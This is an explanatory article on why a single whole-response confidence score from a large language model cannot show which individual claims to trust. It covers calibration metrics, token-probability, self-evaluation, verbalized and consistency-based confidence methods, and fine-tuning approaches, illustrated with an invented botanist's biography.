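# Whole-response confidence in large language models, and why it cannot show which claims to trust

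## What does it mean for a model to be confident in a whole response?

Whole-response confidence is a single number between 0 and 1 assigned to a large language model's whole answer to a question. It represents the probability that the answer is correct. People mainly use it to decide what to do with an unchecked answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a gate in which software acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Researchers call this selective prediction.

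*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) points out that most work on such scores has used questions with very short answers, typically under ten words. People also ask language models for biographies, summaries and explanations, which can contain dozens of factual statements, some true and some false. Whether a single score is still useful for these longer responses depends first on what the score is supposed to mean.

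### One biography, two kinds of output

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Elna Torvik, an invented botanist, and the model writes:

> Elna Torvik was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in 1874. She grew up in Bergen. She studied alpine mosses. She published a field guide to them in 1923.

Everything here is true of the invented Torvik except the birth year, which should be 1881. Each sentence carries one claim, meaning a factual statement that a reader could check on its own. The model can express its confidence by putting one score after the whole text:

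> Elna Torvik was a Norwegian botanist. She was born in 1874. She grew up in Bergen. She studied alpine mosses. She published a field guide to them in 1923. **Confidence: 0.8**

Or it can put a score after every claim:

> Elna Torvik was a Norwegian botanist **(0.95)**. She was born in 1874 **(0.35)**. She grew up in Bergen **(0.9)**. She studied alpine mosses **(0.9)**. She published a field guide to them in 1923 **(0.9)**.

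He, Polisetty and colleagues (2025) give a compact notation for the two formats in *MMBoundary*, which trains models that read both images and text to express confidence at each reasoning step. They write the first format as [z1, z2, ..., zT, c], where zt is the t-th sentence, T is the number of sentences and c is the overall confidence. The second is [z1, c1, z2, c2, ..., zT, cT], where ct is the confidence for the t-th sentence.

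Each sentence in the Torvik text makes a single claim only because the example is so simple. If the model had written that Torvik grew up in Bergen after her birth there in 1874, a single score for that sentence would have covered both true and false claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore uses the second format with claims as the unit. It treats a response as a set of independently verifiable claims, each with its own confidence and a label of 1 for true or 0 for false.

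### What the number refers to

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define confidence as the probability of correctness associated with a prediction. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which confidence is a feeling or a tone of voice. Their classifiers made one prediction for each input, so it was clear which prediction each probability referred to.

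A language model produces its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) notes that one can define confidence for a token, a span of words or the entire generated sequence. Each token has a probability given the tokens before it, but Alves and Vermeersch observe that no quantity produced during generation is the probability that the whole answer is correct. For example, a wrong year can be a very likely continuation of a sentence. Any whole-response score is therefore an estimate that someone has to construct.

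What researchers hope the estimate will track is the model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer correctly and what it cannot. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines three such boundaries, one inside another:

- The universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can express as questions and answers.
- The parametric boundary encloses the knowledge held in one model's parameters, which at least one way of asking will bring out.
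- The outward boundary encloses what the model gets right under every wording that the testers actually tried.

Torvik's birth year could easily fall between the last two if the model answers a direct question with 1881 but writes 1874 in the middle of a biography.

For their experiments, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. They count a question as inside the boundary if the model answers it correctly under greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. They present this as a heuristic, since another way of decoding might produce a better answer, and they limit it to questions with clear-cut answers. They also distinguish uncertainty about a question, which they estimate before the model writes anything, from uncertainty about a particular answer.

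This working definition is a poor fit for a request for a biography. The survey defines boundaries around individual pieces of knowledge, so a single response can include claims on both sides of a boundary, such as four facts about Torvik on one side and her birth year on the other. A model aware of the boundary would then be able to single out the year.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties make a confidence score useful, and they are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies. If a model gives a score of 0.8 to each of 100 predictions, about 80 of them should be correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

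P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A score discriminates if it ranks correct responses above incorrect ones, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) put it in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One groups the answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

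ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins b. n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers ten one-fact questions, gives every answer a score of 0.8, and gets six right. All ten answers fall in one bin with a confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is the difference, 0.2.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the score s and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

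Brier = (1/N) Σ (s(i) − y(i))²

In the example, the six correct answers contribute 0.04 each and the four wrong ones 0.64 each, which average to a Brier score of 0.28. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true probability.

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

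AUROC = P(s(correct) > s(incorrect)) + ½ P(s(correct) = s(incorrect))

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance performance. If all ten answers have a confidence of 0.8, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

If the model instead gives all ten answers 0.6, the ECE drops to zero and the score is perfectly calibrated, but it still gives a user no way to pick out the four wrong answers. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) states that any model that outputs the average outcome for every case is calibrated by definition. A score can also rank answers perfectly and be badly calibrated, as it would be if the six right answers got 0.9 and the four wrong ones got 0.7.

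| Scores for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for all | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the six correct, 0.7 for the four wrong | 0.34 | 0.202 | 1.0 |

The scores with the worst ECE have the best Brier score. Alves and Vermeersch use a decomposition due to Murphy that accounts for this:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

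The reliability error is the squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between groups of answers with different scores, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy (here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). A constant score has a resolution of zero because there is only one group. The 0.9 and 0.7 scores have a resolution of 0.24, the most these ten answers allow, which outweighs their reliability error of 0.202.

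The two defects also differ in how easy they are to repair. Relabelling 0.9 as 1 and 0.7 as 0 would make the last row of the table perfect, but no relabelling can separate answers that share a score. Alves and Vermeersch found this problem in a real model of about two billion parameters. When they prompted it to state its own confidence, the ECE was 0.07, much better than the 0.22 of a small classifier they had trained on the model's internal states. But the stated scores had a resolution of 0.012, against the classifier's 0.064, and took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. Almost every answer passed a threshold of 0.5, and the accepted answers were 82% correct, against 80% for all answers. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because it comes from one small model tested mostly on reading-comprehension questions, but it shows that the constant-score problem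 can occur outside toy examples.

A good AUROC can also mislead. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a simulation in which one scorer used only the difficulty of each question, not the answers. It achieved a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83 because easy questions get more correct answers. Such a scorer gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score. A study's finding that confidence separates good answers from bad ones therefore means different things depending on whether it compared answers to different questions or to the same question.

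### When is a long answer correct?

All these measures assume that each item is either right or wrong, which is mostly reasonable for a one-fact answer. *LitCab* (2023), a calibration method for answers of different lengths, assumes that a phrase or single sentence expresses one idea and gives it one score. It splits paragraphs into claims and scores those separately, because "the response is correct" has at least two reasonable meanings when a response contains many claims.

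In the strict sense, a whole response is correct only if every claim in it is true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, formalise this through entailment, in which an output y is correct if the reference knowledge y\* logically implies it, written y\* ⇒ y. The implication fails if even one claim in the output is false or is not covered by the reference knowledge.

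The alternative is to count. *FActScore* (2023), a widely used method for evaluating long texts, measures the share of claims that a chosen knowledge source supports:

f(y) = (number of supported claims in y) / (number of claims in y)

The Torvik biography is wrong by the strict standard and four-fifths correct by the second. A whole-response confidence of 0.8 could therefore mean an 80% chance that every claim is true, or an expectation that 80% of the claims are true.

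The difference between judging a whole response and judging its individual claims matters more as responses get longer. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research tasks, sorted the responses of the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses containing at least one unconfirmed claim (false, or impossible to verify) rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of claims that were unconfirmed hardly changed, staying between 3.6% and 4.6% across the groups. Somebody who tracked only the share of responses would conclude that the model gets much worse on long answers.

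FActScore measures precision and not coverage, so a biography that correctly gave only Torvik's nationality and profession would receive full marks. Counting every fact equally also gives a trivial detail as much weight as the main point of an answer. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) instead weights each fact by its relevance to the question. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) replaces the binary label with a level of correctness, for instance on a scale from 0 to 5, and represents the model's confidence as a distribution over the levels.

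*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* adopts the counting approach and defines calibration separately for responses and for claims. Let x be a response made up of N claims c1, ..., cN, let yi be 1 if claim ci is true and 0 if it is false, and let y be the average of the yi. In slightly simplified notation, a model is calibrated at the response level (the paper's term is "macro") if

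P(y | f(x) = β) = β, for every β from 0 to 1,

where f(x) is the confidence in the response. It is calibrated at the claim level ("atomic") if

P(yi | f(ci) = βi) = βi, for every βi from 0 to 1,

where f(ci) is the confidence in a single claim. The first formula is a little awkward, since y is now a share and a share is not an event that either happens or fails to happen. The paper's version of ECE makes the practical meaning clear. Among responses with a score of 0.8, the share of true claims should average 80%. The claim-level condition is the familiar one: among claims with a score of 0.8, 80% should be true.

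The two kinds of score also support different decisions. A calibrated score of 0.85 on one claim means a user can accept that claim with roughly a 15% risk of error, whereas a score of 0.85 on the whole response averages over sentences of very uneven reliability, as *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. One can always combine claim scores into a response score, and that paper does so by taking their mean or minimum. The mean suits the counting definition, while the minimum is closer to the strict one, because a response cannot be more likely to be entirely true than its least likely claim.

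He et al. object that earlier work trains and calibrates confidence on the overall response, with a single confidence score c at the end of the sequence [z1, ..., zT, c]. A model trained this way cannot mark which part of its response is doubtful.

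## How can one confidence score be obtained without training the model?

Four families of methods can produce a confidence score from an existing model without changing its parameters. They need different kinds of access to the model, and their scores have different meanings.

| Family | Access needed | Extra cost | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities of the generated tokens | Almost none | How likely the model was to write this exact text |
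| P(True) | Probability of one token in a follow-up prompt | One short call | How strongly the model favours "True" when asked to judge the answer |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short call | The number the model writes when asked for its chance of being right |
| Consistency | Text, plus a way to match answers | Several more answers | How often the model gives the same answer again |

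Each method relies on its score rising and falling with correctness, and some of the scores have no natural cut-off. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, compared three of the families of methods in models that read images and text. They had to fit a threshold on a separate set of questions before they could use token probabilities or agreement to decide whether to trust an answer. A model that states whether it is certain needs no threshold.

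### Token probabilities

Suppose a model answers a question x with a text y of T tokens. Let p(t) be the probability it gave to the t-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product:

P(y | x) = p(1) × p(2) × ... × p(T)

Every factor is at most 1, so long answers get low scores even when each token is nearly certain. Length normalization corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

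C(y) = (p(1) × p(2) × ... × p(T))^(1/T)

An average can hide one improbable token. Suppose the sentence with Elna Torvik's wrong birth year has ten tokens, one of which is the year. The model gives "1874" a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.98. The table compares this sentence with one in which the year also gets 0.98, then repeats the comparison for a 50-token biography.

| Text | Product | Geometric mean |
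|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 10 tokens, the year at 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 50 tokens, all at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 50 tokens, the year at 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

In the biography, the doubtful year lowers the geometric mean by only 0.03. A biography with every token at 0.94 would score lower, although none of its tokens is nearly as doubtful as the year. The product is much more sensitive to the year, but it also gives a 50-token text with no doubtful token less than half the score of a 10-token one.

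Mean token entropy takes into account the alternatives that the model did not write. The entropy at position t is

H(t) = −Σ p(t, v) ln p(t, v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary, and the score for the answer is the mean of H(t) over all positions. Suppose the model writes a token that had a probability of 0.5. If a single rival had the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If five rivals had 0.1 each, it is 1.50. High entropy means low confidence, and since entropy can exceed 1, it can rank answers but is not a probability. It is also an average, so one uncertain position can disappear in a long text here too.

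Duan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2024 called TokenSAR, where SAR stands for "shifting attention to relevance". It gives each token a weight w(t) according to how much the meaning of the answer changes when that token is deleted. The weights add up to 1, and the uncertainty of the answer is

U(y) = −Σ w(t) ln p(t)

Suppose the year has a weight of 0.6 in its sentence and the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.4. The sentence's score, converted back to a probability scale as e^(−U), is then 0.38 instead of 0.84. But if the biography has five sentences of equal weight, the year's share of the total is only 0.12, and the score for the whole text rises to 0.81. Relevance weighting removes the influence of filler words, but the many other relevant words in a long answer still dilute the year's effect on the score.

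All these scores also depend on how an answer is worded. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer but split the probability between them. A model could therefore be certain of the fact and still give each wording a low probability. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by using multiple-choice questions that the model answered with only a letter. In this format, their largest models, with up to 52 billion parameters, gave well-calibrated probabilities.

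That result does not hold for all recent models. Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested 18 open-weight models on 16,637 multiple-choice questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The average probability of the chosen letter exceeded accuracy by 2 to 91 percentage points, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Qwen3.6-27B, had a gap of about 10 points. The 91-point gap came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which chose "I don't know" on most questions and gave the letters it chose an average probability of 98%, so its score mostly describes how certain it was to abstain. But the next largest gap was 68 points, so this model's abstentions do not explain the general pattern.

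Training may explain some of the contrast with 2022. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text, whereas the models in *PROOF* had also been trained to follow instructions. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models trained with human feedback looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the probabilities.

### Self-evaluation with P(True)

Multiple choice is no help with questions that have no list of options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues moved the single-token trick to a second step:

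1. The model answers the question in its own words.
2. A new prompt shows the question with the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false.
3. The score is the probability the model gives to "True" as its reply.

P(True) refers to the correctness of the proposed answer, so it does not matter how many other wordings the answer could have had. The user does need access to token probabilities for the reply, which companies often withhold for closed models. (Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of answering a question correctly, before any answer exists.)

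They tested P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. It separated correct from incorrect answers, and did so better in larger models. Their models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes self-evaluation harder than judging answers in general. Showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped. Putting solved examples in the prompt also helped, but improved calibration much more than AUROC.

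Later results are less encouraging. On five sets of factual questions, P(True) cut the share of wrong answers with high confidence from 88.5% to 39.7%, but ECE only fell from 0.357 to 0.340. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) interprets this as self-evaluation redistributing confidence without aligning it with correctness. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversations in which a question comes up twice, P(True) ranked correct answers well both times. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer with a wrong alternative, and hardly at all when the user repeated the question or agreed with the answer.

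### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for the chance, say from 0 to 100, that its answer is right. One can ask for this number in the same prompt as the question, or in a second message after the model has answered.

Early results were mixed. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that a number obtained this way can outperform token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues, also in 2023, found that the stated numbers were often too high, although more capable models tended to be better calibrated. It adds that the number may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or reacts to the prompt's framing, rather than its underlying uncertainty.

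When the method fails, it is often because the model gives nearly the same number every time. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. GPT-4o was right 76% of the time but stated an average confidence of 99.5%, and its AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same ECE as GPT-4o (0.235 against 0.234) but an AUROC of 0.81.

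A model's token probabilities can give a better confidence signal than the number it states. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Google's small model Gemma 3 4B stated its highest confidence on 97.7% of questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. The entropy of its token probabilities, computed from a single pass, had an AUROC of 0.70.

Stated numbers also tend to be coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Ordinary chat models gave rounded numbers 91% of the time, while reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did so 61% of the time. Rounding creates tied scores, which limit AUROC.

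Asking for a confidence score in a second message can make overconfidence worse. On one set of image questions, Ding and colleagues found that the share of all answers that were both wrong and confident rose from 14% to 67% when Qwen2.5-VL judged its answer in a separate turn. They suggest that the model's earlier answer served as misleading evidence that it knew the subject.

### Consistency and semantic entropy

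Consistency methods ask the same question several times. The model must generate with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls: a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and repeated answers will usually be identical. If K further samples are available, the agreement score for the original answer is

s = (number of samples that match it) / K

A program can match short answers by comparing the text after removing differences in capitals and punctuation, but this misses paraphrases. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same cluster if each implies the other. If q(c) is the share of probability in cluster c, the entropy is

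H = −Σ q(c) ln q(c)

The original method computes q(c) from the model's sequence probabilities. A simpler version counts samples and so needs only text.

Suppose one asks ten times when Torvik was born. Six answers amount to 1881, three to 1874 and one to 1879. The semantic entropy is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

If the six correct answers used three different wordings (one three times, one twice and one once), counting each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy to 1.50. The extra 0.60 would come from differences in wording, not from uncertainty about the year. Ten answers with ten different years would give the maximum entropy of 2.30.

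Entropy measures the spread of all the answers, so it gives one value for the question, while agreement gives each answer its own score. In the same ten samples, 1881 has an agreement score of 0.6 and 1874 has 0.3. A user deciding whether to trust a particular answer therefore needs its agreement score, or at least needs to check that the answer belongs to the largest cluster.

Low agreement does not always indicate error. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rank documents by relevance 20 times. When many documents were relevant, the models put different good ones at the top on different runs, so consistency could fall while quality rose. Biographies pose the same problem, since two accurate ones may include different facts. Scoring single claims instead avoids this problem, and the other three families can also be used to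 score single claims.

Confidence estimates generally improve with more samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured stated confidence, self-consistency and a combination of the two at several sample sizes. Average AUROC rose with the number of samples, and the combination did best. However, each extra sample from a reasoning model takes a lot of compute because the model has to work through the whole problem again.

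### Temperature and Platt scaling

If scores are systematically too high, one can correct them afterwards using a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Platt scaling converts a score s to log-odds, applies a straight-line formula and converts the result back:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

s′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × logit(s) + b))

The constants a and b are the values that best fit the marked answers. For a single score, the simplest form of temperature scaling sets a to 1/T and b to 0, leaving only T to fit. With T = 2, scores of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.91, 0.75 and 0.67.

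The scores are lower but their order is the same. Whenever a is positive, the formula is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the scores, including ties. AUROC depends only on that order, so it cannot change, but ECE can change a great deal.

The guarantee covers rescaling of the final score, not every use of temperature. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) studied dividing a model's raw token scores by T. This can change how answers rank by confidence, because each token's new probability also depends on the probabilities of its alternatives. For example, one answer token might have a probability of 0.55 and 45 alternatives at 0.01 each, while another has a probability of 0.5 and a single alternative at 0.5. With T = 2, the first drops to 0.14 and the second stays at 0.5, which reverses their order.

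Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature adjustment made their models trained with human feedback fairly well calibrated on several tests. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that two forms of temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.357 to between 0.166 and 0.185, but 53% to 69% of wrong answers still had high confidence.

A correction can also go too far in the other direction. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the best ECE on two of its benchmarks, because methods that learn from marked answers can reach an ECE near zero just by giving every answer nearly the same score. Optimization then leads to the same result as the constant score of 0.6 in the earlier ten-question example.

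Correcting confidence scores is also harder when questions vary in difficulty. Michael and colleagues found that their models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Lowering every score to close that gap would improve the puzzle scores but make the science scores worse. No single curve can correct both unless it takes the type of question into account.

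### Results for recent models

Meyer and colleagues ran the most direct recent test on short factual questions. In September 2026 they gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia benchmark. They asked each model for an answer with a confidence score, asked it again about that fixed answer, and then sampled three more answers. Their "P(True)" counts as verbalized confidence because it is a number the model writes in the second step, not a token probability. They dropped one question with a disputed answer, leaving 99.

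| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek | AUROC, Sonnet | ECE, DeepSeek | ECE, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Written "P(True)" | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.133 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 | 0.032 | 0.075 |

The stated numbers did very well here, much better than the older results would suggest. Averaging them with agreement had no statistically reliable benefit. DeepSeek's written "P(True)" was too low, averaging 0.78 when its accuracy was 0.91, whereas Ding and colleagues found that a second message made their model overconfident. Asking afterwards can evidently make the score either too low or too high.

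DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so each error determines about a ninth or an eighth of the AUROC, and one confident mistake more or fewer could move the result by around 0.1. Meyer and colleagues inspected every apparent error and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence, so some of the poor calibration in larger, unchecked studies may be an artefact of the marking.

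Larger studies use other kinds of questions, and their results are more uneven. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly. If it had stated 0.827 every time, its Brier score would have been 0.143, worse than its actual score, so the numbers it gave carried information about which answers were right. Some of that information probably came from recognising types of question. A quarter of the test consists of questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can do well on these just by stating a low number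 whenever it recognises the type.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* compares calibration and discrimination on difficult reasoning benchmarks. In three sets of results, the confidence stated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low ECE, between 0.025 and 0.075, but its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, ECE ranged from 0.08 to 0.22 and AUROC from 0.66 to 0.81. Recent models can therefore be well calibrated on average even when their confidence is mediocre at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

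*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. Models from several families gave high confidence to wrong answers. When they said they did not know, their scores were close to zero, so the scores added little to what the answers already said. The study searched for questions that trigger particular kinds of hallucination, so its results do not estimate how often this happens on ordinary questions. They do give a reason to check how any test with a high AUROC grades "I don't know". If the test counts those answers as errors, their near-zero scores will raise the AUROC without helping to identify false statements.

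Overconfidence also persists in systems that search for evidence before they answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence scores were between 90% and 100%. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of scores and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, but it was mildly overconfident when irrelevant material surrounded the evidence.

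Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Neither observation measures calibration, but both concern models newer than most of those in the academic studies.

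On current evidence, stated confidence from strong models is a useful signal on short factual questions, and results from 2023 are not a good reason to dismiss it. But an AUROC of 0.95 is probably not typical, and the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of method.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

The confidence score depends on how the prompt is worded, even for the same model and answer. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again with two prompts. One asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. The other asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which they subtracted from one.

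These questions are logically equivalent to the original, but the scores changed by an average of 0.043 to 0.084, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Only 8% to 9% of the answers were wrong, so rewording the prompt could change the decision on nearly as many answers as there were errors to catch. No wording was consistently better. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. Anyone who sets a threshold should therefore test it with the exact prompt they intend to use.

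### Errors that repeat across samples

Agreement has a different weakness, because a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every sample. Ten answers that all give 1874 as Torvik's birth year have a semantic entropy of zero, the same as ten answers that all give 1881.

Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A correct answer can at best tie with such an error on the agreement score. Even if DeepSeek's other five errors had ranked below every correct answer, the score's AUROC for DeepSeek could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½) / 9 = 0.78. The observed value was 0.765, so the repeated errors account for most of the shortfall from a perfect 1. More samples might break the unanimity in some cases, but they will not help with an error that the model makes almost every time.

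Agreement is not always the weaker signal. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared self-consistency, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Self-consistency had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did better on the error rate among accepted answers. With so few questions, the differences were within the margin of error, and no signal was reliable enough to use alone for deciding when to abstain.

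One option is to vary more than the random sampling. Ding and colleagues tried rewording the questions and comparing answers from different models. For Qwen2.5-VL on one dataset, a yes-or-no confidence judgement correctly indicated whether the answer was right in 54% of cases with ordinary sampling, 80% with reworded questions and 82% with several models. Neither change affected the result for LLaVA-1.5 on the same dataset, and both lowered it on another. These methods can expose an error that depends on a particular prompt or set of parameters, but a user has to check the answer against an outside source to find a mistake that all the models share.

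## How have models been taught by example to state confidence or admit ignorance?

The methods so far take the model as it is. A different approach is to train it on examples that show when to be confident and when to admit ignorance. Most work of this kind follows one recipe:

1. Ask the model a large number of questions.
2. Measure how often it answers correctly, or how often its answers agree with one another.
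3. Turn the result into a label, such as "70%", "I am sure" or "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on the questions and labels until it produces the labels itself.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, blame much of the problem on ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to guess by training it to complete every answer, even when it knows nothing about the question. The labels marking what a model knows have to come from the model being trained, because other models and people know different things.

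### Labels from measured accuracy

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans say they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its answers in ordinary language. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, which they sorted into narrow types by operation, number of digits and number format. Each training example gave a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label, which was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, written as a percentage or as one of five words.

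Every answer to the same type of question therefore received the same numerical confidence label, whether it was right or wrong. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. For example, a correct answer to 10 × 10 might get low confidence because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

They then tested the model on two other kinds of arithmetic. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The constant is the single number that scored best on the training questions.

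| Source of confidence | Questions with several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The fine-tuned model clearly did best on the first set, even though GPT-3 was far more accurate there than on the training questions (a median of 65% against 21%). On the second set, the fine-tuned model did no better than the constant and worse than the untrained token probabilities. It also seemed to output only percentages that had appeared in its training data. Fifty examples in a prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 already had some internal representation of its uncertainty.

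Kadavath and colleagues used a finer label to train P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with "I don't know". For a prediction p, the average loss on that question is

L = −(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p)

If two thirds of the labels for a question are "yes", the training loss is smallest when the model predicts 2/3, so the repeated yes-or-no labels teach it a probability. Kadavath and colleagues read this number from an extra layer at the last token of the question, before the model has written any answer.

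On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It also depended on material in the prompt. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a relevant Wikipedia article.

It is less clear how much P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows. A high score could just mean that a question is easy for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only it got right and 0.408 on questions that only the other got right. The second model's corresponding averages were 0.477 and 0.409. The models have some self-knowledge, but a gap of about six points is small given that each model got every question in one group right and every question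 in the other wrong.

### Teaching a model to say that it is unsure

R-Tuning replaces the number with two phrases. Take the question "In what year was Elna Torvik born?", with 1881 in the answer key:

1. The model answers the question once and gives 1874.
2. A program compares this with the key. They differ, so the question goes into the uncertain set. An answer of 1881 would have put it in the certain set.
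3. The program writes a training text with the question, the answer from the key (1881), a query about whether the answer is accurate, and the words "I am unsure". Texts for the certain set end in "I am sure".
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce both the answer and the closing words.
5. In use, the model answers a new question first. The user then adds the query, and the model completes it with "sure" or "unsure".

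During training, "I am unsure" always follows a correct answer, because the answer is taken from the answer key. The phrase marks questions the model got wrong before training. In use, the phrase follows the model's own finished answer, which may be wrong.

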